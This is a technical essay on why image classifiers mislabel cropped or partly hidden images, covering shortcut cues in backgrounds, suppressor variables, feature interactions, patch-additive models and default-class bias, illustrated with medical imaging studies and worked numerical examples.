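If a network can still name the class after the object is removed, the rest of the image must contain a cue. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, on photographs with the lesion blacked out, then on photographs in which a large rectangle also hid its shape and size. The networks still did far better than chance. They also exceeded a published benchmark based on dermatologists' performance, but the comparison is loose because the dermatologists had judged different images. Sourget and colleagues add that the study tested its networks only on the type of image they had trained on, and did not check whether clinicians could make the diagnosis without the lesion.

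Other studies crop each image to a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, usually from a corner. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) reports earlier results for networks trained on such patches. On Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits, the network identified the person from a seemingly blank piece of background with 87.8 per cent accuracy, against 3.57 per cent for random guessing. On Kvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, accuracy was 30.75 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

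This is probably because the images of one class often come from the same session, with the same lighting and camera settings. Erukude and colleagues found a weaker effect in Imagenette, whose photographs come from many sources. Accuracy on patches from its images was about 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten classes.

In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) extended the method to thirteen cancer datasets and four types of CNN. Networks trained on the patches were up to 93 per cent accurate. The researchers argue that the patches contain no clinical information, so accuracy above chance must come from bias in the datasets.

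This is hard to accept for every dataset. One of the five patches comes from the centre of the image, where the lesion often is. In microscope images of tissue, even a corner patch may show tissue, and its colour or texture could differ between cancer and healthy samples. High accuracy can also be less impressive than it looks. In one part of BreakHis, a breast tissue collection, 1,437 of 2,081 images show cancer, so always answering "cancer" gives an accuracy of 69 per cent. The whole collection contains 7,909 images from only 82 patients. If images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, a network can gain accuracy by recognising that patient's tissue or its staining.

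Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to the physician's experiment in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, a study of farm photographs. They trained four types of CNN on whole images, then tested them on patches without retraining. Average patch accuracy was above chance in six of eight datasets. The table shows the four datasets with the largest margins above chance.

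| Dataset | Number of classes | Chance | Whole images | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% |
| Cassava | 5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% |

Slightly more than half of the images in DeepWeeds show none of the eight weed species, so a network that called every patch "no weed" would be right about 52 per cent of the time. This imbalance makes the dataset seem a stronger case of context giving away the label than it is. When Dalal and colleagues tested on equal numbers of images from each class, patch accuracy fell close to chance, so the networks had apparently learned very little about the label from the patches. "No weed" is also often the correct part label for a patch of soil.

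WeedCrop is even more unbalanced. The team's figures for random guessing imply that about 93 per cent of the test images belong to one class. On a balanced test set, two of the four networks had an accuracy of almost exactly 50 per cent and a precision, averaged over the two labels, of about 25 per cent. (Precision is the share of a label's uses that are correct.) A network that gives every patch the same label would get these values, because its precision is 50 per cent for that label and counts as 0 for the one it never uses. The directional bias is therefore complete in this case, but it could not be seen from the ordinary accuracy of 91 per cent.

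OpenSprayer is better evidence of a shortcut than Cassava or WeedCrop, because all four networks stayed above chance after balancing, whereas only some did in the other two datasets. The three patch studies share an author, Lior Shamir, and a method, so they do not independently confirm one another. They show that background can predict the label in some popular datasets, but accuracy above chance on a patch may come from a shortcut, from remnants of the object or from a preference for the largest class.

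### Masking the lungs as a remedy

If the surroundings mislead the classifier, developers could remove them before training. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) tried this on 10,486 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, with five abnormalities: mass, nodule, pneumonia, edema (fluid in the lungs) and fibrosis (scarring). They trained two CNNs on complete X-rays, on X-rays with a tight mask around the lungs, and on X-rays with a loose mask that left more of the heart and chest wall visible. The table gives the AUCs, averaged over five random splits of the data.

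| Network and measure | Complete films | Tight mask | Loose mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, mean of five abnormalities | 0.794 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| ResNet50, pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| ResNet50, normal films | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.791 |
| DenseNet121, mean of five abnormalities | 0.783 | 0.777 | 0.782 |
| DenseNet121, pneumonia | 0.706 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| DenseNet121, normal films | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.773 |

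The tight mask slightly reduced both networks' accuracy, most clearly for pneumonia. The loose mask recovered most of the loss. It also made ResNet50 significantly better at telling normal films from abnormal ones, but DenseNet121 did not benefit. Miao and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the mask to suit the network and the task rather than apply one by default.

With the tight mask, ResNet50 detected fewer abnormalities (60 per cent instead of 63) and recognised more of the normal films (64 per cent instead of 61). These changes are in the same direction as the physician's, but tiny. The second is well within the variation between splits, and the researchers had tuned the thresholds for the abnormalities separately for each network. Retraining on masked films evidently prevents a collapse like the one in the physician's experiment.

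This study could not test whether masking protects against shortcuts, because the training and test films came from the same collection and any shortcut in the outer film worked equally well in both. A lower AUC with the mask could mean that the network had lost either a real sign of disease or a shortcut, and only the first would be a drawback of masking. Films of the same patient may also have appeared in both training and testing, which could have made all the results look better than they are. It would be more informative to test both networks on films from another hospital, masked for the network trained on masked films and unmasked for the other. A lung mask would still leave in place any shortcut inside the lungs, such as a chest drain that crosses them.

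### When context helps

Classifiers trained on whole images can also perform better when the surroundings are removed. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) re-examined ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, had done very badly on it. When Borji gave them the objects alone instead of the whole scenes, their performance improved by around 20 to 30 per cent but remained far below their level on ImageNet.

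The networks were the same, so cropping must have made the images easier for them. ImageNet photographs often show one large object near the centre, whereas an ObjectNet scene may contain several objects, and the one to be named may be quite small. A crop of the right object can therefore resemble the training images more than the whole scene does, so a network trained on whole images won't necessarily do worse on parts.

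In the eye images that Sourget and colleagues tested, the area around the optic disc did not help either. Their glaucoma models reached an AUC of 0.78 when trained and tested on the disc alone, 0.68 on complete images, and only 0.44 when a rectangle hid the disc. One would expect these results from a classifier that uses the right structure, but the dataset had only 1,345 images, and a further test suggested that the models were using the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma.

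Whether context should influence a diagnosis depends on how stable its relation to the disease is. If the appearance of the lung and the context are independent of each other among patients with pneumonia, and also among those without, their evidence multiplies:

odds of pneumonia = prior odds × evidence from the lung × evidence from the context

Each evidence term is the frequency of a feature in patients with pneumonia divided by its frequency in patients without it. Suppose one film in ten shows pneumonia, so the prior odds are 1/9, and a faint shadow in the lung is six times as common with pneumonia as without. For a film with the shadow, the odds of pneumonia are 6/9, a probability of 0.40. Now suppose the hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 60 per cent of its pneumonia patients but only 20 per cent of the others. If the film with the shadow also comes from the portable machine,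 the odds triple to 2, and the probability rises to 0.67.

In that hospital, the machine is evidence of pneumonia, and a classifier that uses it will be right more often. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the machine's presence is unrelated to pneumonia, so the correct probability for the same shadow is 0.40, but the classifier still returns 0.67. If a physician crops out every trace of the machine, 0.40 is also the best estimate from what remains, and "normal" is the right label at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier is therefore not always mistaken when a crop loses its label because the removed context was informative.

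The same context can be proper evidence for one condition and a shortcut for another. The resident in Sourget and colleagues' study repeatedly lacked information about whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. A heart looks larger in a front-to-back film, so a radiologist needs this information to judge its size. Hospitals also tend to take front-to-back films of patients too ill to stand. A classifier that raises its pneumonia score for every such film is using the patient's general state in place of signs in the lung.

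## Features that need other regions to be read correctly

A classifier can mislabel a region shown alone even if its training images contain no shortcut. Some features can be interpreted only by comparing them with another region, and cropping removes that region.

### Two regions and a lamp

Suppose every image has two regions. Region 1 shows tissue whose brightness depends on the label, and region 2 shows a plain reference surface. The lamp varies from image to image and brightens both regions equally:

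x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The label *s* is +1 in half of the images (positive) and −1 in the other half (negative). The lamp's contribution, *d*, is independent of the label and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. (About 7 per cent of its values are below zero, which is impossible for real light but does no harm here.)

Since x₁ − x₂ = s, a classifier that labels an image positive whenever x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 never makes a mistake. It needs region 2, which contains no information about the label, to remove the noise from region 1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. A shortcut, by contrast, predicts the label by itself. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two equations with different symbols, following a 2014 paper on brain imaging by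 Haufe and others.

When a fill hides region 2, the same classifier has to label the image from region 1 and the fill. The table shows its scores for four such images.

| Label | Lamp | Region 1 | Region 2 | Score, whole image | Score, region 2 set to 0 | Score, region 2 set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| negative | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| negative | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
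| positive | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

With a black fill (0), the classifier subtracts nothing and labels all four images positive. With the average brightness (3) as the fill, it gets the first two right and the last two wrong. No classifier could get all four right from region 1 alone, because the first and third images look identical there but have different labels.

The error rates for the whole population follow from the normal distribution. In negative images, region 1 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so it falls below 0, one standard deviation under its mean, in 16 per cent of cases. The classifier labels the other 84 per cent positive. In positive images, the mean is 4, two standard deviations above 0, so the classifier labels 98 per cent positive.

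| What the classifier receives | Positives labelled positive | Negatives labelled positive | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Region 1, with region 2 set to 0 | 98% | 84% | 0.76 |
| Region 1, with region 2 set to 3 | 69% | 31% | 0.76 |
| Region 1, with region 2 set to 6 | 16% | 2% | 0.76 |
| Region 2, with region 1 set to 0 | 7% | 7% | 0.50 |
| Region 2, with region 1 set to 3 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

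Removing region 2 lowers the AUC from 1.00 to 0.76, whatever the fill. This drop reflects the lost information but, as with the six cropped films, not the directional bias, which is towards "positive" with a black fill and towards "negative" with a bright one. Region 2 contains no evidence for either class, yet the classifier labels it "negative" in 93 per cent of cases when it is shown alone on black. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the region contains strong evidence for the negative class.

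For any classifier that adds up weighted features, a short formula gives the average shift:

average change in score = weight of the hidden feature × (fill − the feature's mean)

Region 2 has a weight of −1, so filling it with black raises the average score by 3, and filling it with 6 lowers the average by 3. Only filling it with its mean leaves the average unchanged. In the version by Wilming and colleagues, the noise averages zero, so setting a feature to zero doesn't shift the average score. They also let the noise in the two features be only partly correlated. The best weight on the suppressor, relative to the weight on the informative feature, is then −c × s₁/s₂, where *c* is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If the two deviations are equal and the correlation is 0.5, the suppressor's weight is half as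 large as the informative feature's, and a fill other than the mean would shift the average score half as much.

Filling region 2 with its mean gives an error rate of 31 per cent, the lowest possible from region 1 alone. The decision rule becomes x₁ − 3 ≥ 0, which sets the threshold at 3, midway between the class means of 2 and 4. This is the best threshold for region 1, and a model retrained on region 1 would learn the same one. But the mean fill is optimal only because the classes are equally common. If one image in ten were positive, the best threshold would be about 7.4.

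### Livers and kidneys

Ultrasound diagnosis of fatty liver is much like the lamp example. Fat makes the liver look brighter, but so does turning up the machine's gain. Doctors therefore compare the liver with the right kidney in the same image. *Quantitative ultrasound approaches for diagnosis and monitoring hepatic steatosis* describes a computerised version, the hepatorenal index, which compares the brightness of the two organs at similar depths to correct for machine settings and the patient's build.

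If gain multiplies the brightness of both organs, dividing one brightness by the other cancels the gain, just as subtraction cancels the lamp. Suppose a healthy liver is as bright as the kidney and a fatty liver is twice as bright. A liver brightness of 2 can then mean a fatty liver at a gain of 1 or a healthy liver at a gain of 2. The kidney's brightness distinguishes the two cases, because it is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. A classifier that had learned this comparison might treat a blacked-out kidney as a sign of very low gain and label every liver fatty.

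*MR and Ultrasound for Liver Fat Assessment in Children* notes that the index requires a healthy right kidney as its reference and seems to vary between scanner manufacturers. A diseased kidney that is too bright would make a fatty liver look normal, even in the complete image.

Some developers keep the reference region. Rhyou and Yoo (2021), in *Cascaded Deep Learning Neural Network for Automated Liver Steatosis Diagnosis*, remove everything except the liver and kidney from the ultrasound image before a network grades the disease. It is less clear whether networks benefit from seeing the kidney. In *Deep Learning Techniques for Fatty Liver Using Multi-View Ultrasound Images*, a model trained on both liver views and kidney-liver views had the highest accuracy. The model trained only on liver views had the lowest specificity, meaning the highest rate of false alarms, which fits the idea that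 it lacked a reference. However, the model trained only on kidney-liver views had the lowest accuracy. The models were trained on different views of the patient, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of removing the kidney.

### Ratios of size

Like brightness, heart size has to be compared with another region. Radiologists divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest, and the usual limit for a normal heart is 0.50, although *Segmentation-based cardiomegaly detection based on semi-supervised estimation of cardiothoracic ratio* mentions 0.55 as an alternative. Under the 0.50 limit, a heart 14 centimetres wide is normal in a chest 30 centimetres wide (0.47) but enlarged in a chest 26 centimetres wide (0.54).

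With *h* for the width of the heart and *c* for the width of the chest, the rule h/c > 0.5 is equivalent to

h − 0.5c > 0

This is the lamp rule with a weight of −0.5 on the second feature, chest width. If enlarged hearts are equally common in wide and narrow chests, chest width alone contains no information about the label and is a suppressor. Setting chest width to zero makes the formula classify every heart as enlarged. Cropping to the heart and enlarging the crop to full size could have the same effect, because the heart then fills the frame. A network does not measure widths this explicitly, so its output when the chest wall is missing is harder to predict than the formula's.

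A study of the cup-to-disc ratio, which is used to diagnose glaucoma, comes closer to a direct test. Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, trained CNNs to estimate the vertical ratio from 23,930 retinal photographs of 6,486 patients at a Belgian hospital. They hid either a circle centred on the optic disc or everything outside it, and trained a new network for each size of circle. They also tested a fixed model, without retraining it, on the images with the disc hidden.

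The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always answering with the average ratio.

| What the network receives | Type of test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Complete photograph | none | 0.77 |
| Central circle of 30%, including the whole disc | retrained model | 0.77 |
| Central circle of 2.5% | retrained model | 0.13 |
| Central circle of 1% | retrained model | 0.01 |
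| All but the central 60% | retrained model | 0.37 |
| All but the central 60% | fixed model | 0.17 |
| All but the central 20%, with the disc hidden | fixed model | 0.00 |

Estimates of the cup-to-disc ratio were as accurate from the whole disc alone as from the complete photograph. Estimates from the smallest circle had an average error of 0.189, barely better than the 0.19 from always guessing the mean. Poor estimates are expected when the edge of the disc, which is needed for the denominator, is hidden, but the smallest circle probably also hides the edge of the cup, which is needed for the numerator. Showing the complete cup and hiding only the rim around it would better isolate the effect of the missing denominator.

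The results for the small circles come from retrained models, so they do not show how a whole-image classifier would treat these parts. The fixed-model results are worse at every size and, oddly, worst when only the disc is hidden. Hiding more of the retina can't add information, so the black circle itself must have disturbed the estimates.

Hemelings and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma. Without retraining, the AUC was at most 0.03 lower than with it, a much smaller loss than the loss in R² for the ratio. Part of this difference may come from the measures, since shifting all estimates equally lowers R² but doesn't change the AUC. These results therefore would not show a strong directional bias in the glaucoma classifier.

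With the smallest circle, which was useless for estimating the ratio, a retrained network still detected glaucoma with an AUC of 0.67. The disc's centre may contain some other sign of the disease. Glaucoma was also much more common in older patients (a correlation of 0.56), so the network may have been using signs of age, such as the eye's colour or clarity.

### Signs that change their meaning

In the examples so far, the second region corrects the first by some amount, but it can also reverse the first region's meaning. Radiographers put a letter on a chest X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. If the heart points to the wrong side of the image and the letter is in its usual place, the patient may have dextrocardia, a condition in which the heart lies on the right. If the letter is also on the wrong side, someone probably flipped the film.

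Suppose that 20 of 10,000 films are flipped and that one other film shows dextrocardia. If the films are cropped to remove the letter, 21 hearts point the wrong way, and the best label for each is "normal", which is right 20 times out of 21. A whole-image classifier that treats a missing letter like a letter in its usual place labels all 21 "dextrocardia". The letters in the corner are legitimate evidence here, although they acted as a shortcut for the physician's classifier.

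Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In the purest case, two features *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the label is their product. Neither feature alone contains any information about the label, but together they determine it. If *b* is set to 0, the score a × b is 0 for every image, so a classifier with its threshold at 0 gives every image the same label.

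*Position paper* (Tomaszewska and Biecek, 2024) collects everyday cases in which the label depends on how objects relate. An engine, a carriage and a tunnel show a train entering or leaving the tunnel, depending on their order. A silver hoop may be a ring or a bracelet, and only a nearby object of known size can show which. Tomaszewska and Biecek compare these relations to the interaction terms of statistical models, and criticize ordinary heatmaps because they would highlight the same objects in both versions of a scene.

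### Models that add up their patches

One could try to avoid interactions by design. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network called BagNet that scores small patches of an image separately and averages the results:

score of the image = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The model computes each *e*, the evidence from one patch, without access to the other patches. A patch therefore contributes the same amount in any image, and a show-only test of that patch measures its contribution exactly. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the model's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as for AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

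The drawback of a BagNet is that it ignores how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge remark that an image of five loose wheels would have more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. The design suits diseases with small, local signs. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) report good accuracy for a version that detects diabetic retinopathy from small lesions in the retina. *This actually looks like that* (2024) describes another that detects drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, about as well as standard networks. But a BagNet could not learn the dextrocardia rule if the heart and the letter never appeared in the same patch.

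A patch's contribution to the score is well defined, but it is not the patch's label. Brendel and Bethge found that their model often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. The fingers contribute to "tench", though nobody would label a patch of fingers as a fish. The score in the lamp example, x₁ − x₂, is also a sum of separate contributions. Region 2 contributes −d, which is usually negative, but this is not evidence for the negative class.

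One study suggests how this could bias part labels in practice. In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets* (2021), Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues trained a BagNet to predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors consider hardly possible. The BagNet did as well as Inception-v3, a more complicated network. Patches from the optic disc contributed mostly to "male", and patches from the macula, the area of sharpest vision, mostly to "female".

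Every normal eye has both a disc and a macula. If the disc contributes to "male" in women's eyes as well as men's, the classifier will label a crop of a woman's disc "male". The invented contributions below show how a classifier that classifies every whole image correctly can still make this mistake. A positive total means "male".

| Version | Person | Disc | Macula | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
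| A | man | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| A | woman | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| B | man | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | woman | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Version A labels every disc "male" and every macula "female". Version B, which differs only by moving 2 points from the disc to the macula, labels all four parts correctly. Both versions give each complete photograph the same total, so training for accuracy on complete photographs doesn't favor B. Version A's scores still separate male discs (3) from female discs (1), but its threshold of 0 is too low for discs. This directional bias involves no shortcut, no missing information and no interaction between regions.

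In the real BagNet, the contributions may also reflect true local differences. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) mentions earlier scans that suggested retinal thickness differs between the sexes. We cannot distinguish such differences from an arbitrary split of the total using the averages for the disc and macula.

Brendel and Bethge measured how far ordinary networks are from being additive. They replaced patches of a photograph with their average colour, one at a time and then all together. In an additive model, the changes in score from the single replacements add up to the change from the joint one. For VGG-16, an older CNN, the sum of the single changes was closely correlated with the joint change when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between patches.

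Correlation is a weak test, though. If the score is the product a × b and the fill is 0, hiding either feature removes the entire score, so the two single changes add up to exactly twice the joint change. This sum correlates perfectly with the joint change across images, even though the score depends only on the interaction between the features.

### Is a suppressor important?

Methods that explain a classifier's output often give each region an importance score, and researchers disagree about what score region 2 should get. Some take importance to mean influence on the model's output, which makes region 2 very important, because hiding it raises the error rate from 0 to at least 31 per cent. With squared error and mean fills, hiding region 2 raises the error by 4 points and hiding region 1 raises it by 5, so the two seem almost equally important. Wilming and colleagues proved for their version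 of the example that such removal tests and most of the other popular methods they examined give the suppressor a non-zero score.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Its example is a blood marker for a disease whose normal level differs between men and women, although both get the disease equally often. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline. A clinician who sees "sex" among the important features may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

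Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend the argument to images, where lighting or weather could be suppressors. They also question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. The output x₁ − x₂ always equals *s*, so turning up the lamp changes both regions but not the output. Painting over region 2 does change the output, but it creates an image that no lamp could have produced. Haufe and colleagues add that simple additive models, which many researchers consider interpretable without further tools, have the same problem because they too put weight on suppressors.

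Requiring an association with the label solves the lamp example but fails for interactions. If the label is the product of *a* and *b*, neither feature is associated with it alone, and a method that examined them one by one would call both unimportant. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make this objection themselves. (Their example lets the features be 0 or 1, for which it does not hold, since a 0 in either feature already settles the product. It works with −1 and +1.)

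They start from the Shapley value, a standard importance score that averages how much a feature changes the prediction when added to each possible set of the other features. Take the image with a region 1 brightness of 4 and a region 2 brightness of 3. With neither region known, the expected label is 0, midway between −1 and +1. Region 1 alone raises it to 0.24, region 2 alone leaves it at 0, and both together raise it to 1. Region 1 therefore adds 0.24 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.62. Region 2 adds 0 if it comes first and 0.76 if it comes second, which gives 0.38.

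Martin and Haufe show how a Shapley value can mislead. In their example, blood glucose rises with diabetes and with the carbohydrates a patient ate at breakfast. Under their formula, a glucose reading of 120 implies a 74 per cent probability of diabetes if carbohydrate intake was 20, but less than 1 per cent if it was 60, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. The Shapley value for a large breakfast is therefore negative, which could be misread as meaning that eating more protects against diabetes.

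An alternative, the cc-Shapley value, treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand instead of observing them. If the experimenter sets the glucose reading, breakfast no longer provides any information about diabetes, so its importance is zero. The method credits glucose with the help that breakfast gives in interpreting the glucose level. If region 2's brightness directly affects region 1's, the method likewise gives region 2 a value of 0 and leaves region 1 at 0.62. Two features that interact both keep a non-zero value if both are causes of the label.

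These results depend on knowing what causes what. If a lamp brightens both regions, setting region 2 by hand does not change region 1, and region 1's value drops to 0.24. Neither region then gets credit for the comparison that makes the classifier perfect. Martin and Haufe assume there are no such hidden common causes. They also caution that the method needs features with a fixed meaning, which pixels lack because the same position may show heart in one film and lung in the next.

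The two definitions suit different purposes. Someone deciding which regions to keep in a crop needs to know that removing region 2 will ruin the prediction, which a measure of influence shows. A radiologist looking for signs of disease needs to know that region 2 contains none, so giving it a high importance score would be an error.

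## Missing evidence read as evidence for one class

A radiologist calls a chest X-ray normal after searching both lungs and finding nothing wrong. A classifier trained to distinguish "pneumonia" from "normal" can therefore fit its training X-rays by outputting "normal" whenever it detects no signs of infection. Such a classifier also outputs "normal" when someone has painted the lungs black in the image, because it detects no signs there either. "Normal" is its default class, the one it outputs when evidence of pneumonia is missing for any reason.

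*Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) describes a related asymmetry in brain scans. Because a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, every pixel is equally important for the label "no tumour". A crop of healthy tissue contains only a fraction of the evidence for that label, and a black area contains none.

### Three regions, two of them black

Suppose a film has three regions that may each show a sign of disease. Half of the films are positive. Each region shows the sign on 73 per cent of positive films and 27 per cent of negative films, independently of the other regions. Because the sign is about 2.7 times as common on positive films, each region that shows it adds about 1 to the log-odds that the film is positive (the natural logarithm of the odds, which is the score *z* in the logistic formula). Each region without the sign subtracts about 1.

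A film with signs in all three regions scores +3, which gives a probability of 0.95. If someone blacks out two of the regions, a classifier that treats black as "no sign" computes 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27 and the label "negative". But the hidden regions could contain anything, so they should count as 0. The correct score is +1, for a probability of 0.73.

| Input | Score if hidden regions count as −1 | Probability | Score if hidden regions count as 0 | Probability |
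|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three signs, nothing hidden | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Two signs, one region hidden | 1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.88 |
| One sign, two regions hidden | −1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 |
| One region without a sign, two hidden | −3 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Everything hidden | −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |

This classifier labels every lone region "negative", whether or not it contains a sign. Every score is too low by the same 2 points, so the AUC for lone regions is unaffected, and a threshold of −2 would restore the right labels. A hide-one test on the first film would not reveal the problem, because the label stays "positive" whichever region is hidden.

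The cause is easier to see in a shorter version of the classifier's rule, where *k* is the number of signs it detects:

z = −3 + 2k

The deductions for absent signs are now part of the constant, so they apply whether or not the regions are visible. A better rule would add 1 for each black region. Training on whole films doesn't favor this rule, because those films have no black regions, so both rules fit them equally well.

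### Networks that encode absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (*What is Missing?*, 2026) trained a small CNN to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Every image contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative connection to one that responds to green. It was therefore high when other colours were present and green was missing.

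In this network, the support for the label "no green pixel" comes from visible content instead of a constant. Blacking out only the green pixel produces that label, but blacking out the whole image also removes the support for it. A classifier's output for a blank image may therefore not reliably show which class it defaults to when only part of an image is hidden.

Hesse and colleagues found similar inhibition in networks trained on ImageNet. They took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel of a ResNet-50 and pasted a small patch into a corner. The average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random one, but only 0.03 with patches chosen because they suppressed the channel. Some channels responded to one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed, so cropping out those features could raise the score for the wrong breed. The experiment does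 not show how often such inhibition determines the label.

The default class can also be the diseased one. In a collection of skin photographs, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches. The team exaggerated this pattern by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant ones. The table shows how many images the resulting networks classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

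| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images, no correction | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Correction for the patch as evidence of "benign" | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Correction for the patch's effect on both classes | 74% | 88% | 43% |
| Images without the artificial bias | 84% | 77% | not reported |

Without correction, the network labelled almost everything "malignant" unless it contained a patch. The first correction penalised using the patch as evidence of "benign", but the network could still use the patch's absence as evidence of "malignant". The second correction penalised both uses.

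Hesse and colleagues conclude that the second correction removed the bias, because the corrected network's average accuracy on images without patches matched the 81 per cent of the network trained without the artificial bias. The figures for each class support this conclusion less well. Adding a patch still reduced the corrected network's accuracy on malignant images from 88 to 43 per cent. In a balanced sample without patches, it would label 57 per cent of images "malignant", compared with 46.5 per cent for the network trained without the bias.

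### Predicting sex with part of the body hidden

In *A convolutional neural network-based system to prevent patient misidentification in FDG-PET examinations*, Kawauchi, Hirata and colleagues (2019) reported how errors shift between two classes when different regions of a scan are hidden. FDG-PET scans show how much of a radioactive sugar each tissue takes up. The researchers trained a CNN to predict a patient's sex from these scans, so that a hospital could notice when one was filed under the wrong name. They used scans of 6,462 patients, 56 per cent of them men, with 4,462 patients for training and 2,000 for testing.

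They then covered parts of the body with the average brightness of the image. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of people the network would label "male" in a sample with equal numbers of men and women. This share is half the men's accuracy plus half the women's error rate.

| Hidden region | Men correct | Women correct | Labelled "male" in a balanced sample |
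|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94% | 50.5% |
| Head | 94% | 98% | 48% |
| Chest | 99% | 89% | 55% |
| Abdomen | 89% | 98% | 45.5% |
| Pelvis | 86% | 57% | 64.5% |
| Head and chest | 97% | 91% | 53% |
| Abdomen and pelvis | 80% | 61% | 59.5% |

Hiding the pelvis shifted the predictions strongly towards "male", while hiding the abdomen shifted them slightly towards "female". This suggests that the network has no fixed default class for missing regions, because such a default should have shifted the predictions in the same direction whichever region was hidden. Hiding both regions together shifted the predictions less than hiding the pelvis alone, as expected if the two effects partly cancel.

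The evidence for the pelvis is much stronger than for the other regions. If the test set had the same proportion of women as the whole collection, it included about 880 women, and with that many, a 37-point fall in the network's accuracy on them is far too large to be chance. Hiding the abdomen changed the accuracies by only 4 to 6 points. The network's accuracy on complete images was 3 to 4 points lower in this experiment than in the main one, where it was 98 per cent for both sexes, so differences of a few points may reflect variation between training runs.

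More importantly, Kawauchi and colleagues masked the images and then repeated both training and testing. Each network had learned from bodies with the same region hidden, and a gap that appears in every training image cannot indicate one sex. The table therefore does not show how a network trained on complete scans would respond to a hidden pelvis.

When the pelvis was hidden, accuracy fell much further for women than for men. A simple default-class explanation predicts the opposite. The testes were visible in every image of a typical man, so a network that treated their absence as evidence of "female" would mistake men for women. The rest of the body may have contained better evidence for men than for women, and the larger number of men in the training data could have added to the imbalance. But a preference for the larger class cannot explain why the imbalance reversed when the abdomen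 was hidden.

Kawauchi and colleagues list as a limitation that their whole-body model could not recognise images of the pelvis alone. This is the physician's situation, but they do not report the model's accuracy on such images or say which sex it predicted more often.

### A separate network for each region

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Use of deep learning in forensic sex estimation of virtual pelvic models*, made three-dimensional bone models from the CT scans of 862 adults. They cut six regions from the left half of each pelvis and trained a separate network to estimate sex from images of each region alone. The test set contained 87 women and 85 men.

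| Region | AUC | Women correct | Men correct | Labelled "male" in a balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the pubic bone | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Back of the pubic bone | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Pelvic inlet | 1.00 | 99% | 94% | 48% |
| Greater sciatic notch | 0.97 | 92% | 94% | 51% |
| Ischium | 0.93 | 91% | 81% | 45% |
| Acetabulum (hip socket) | 0.82 | 77% | 71% | 47% |

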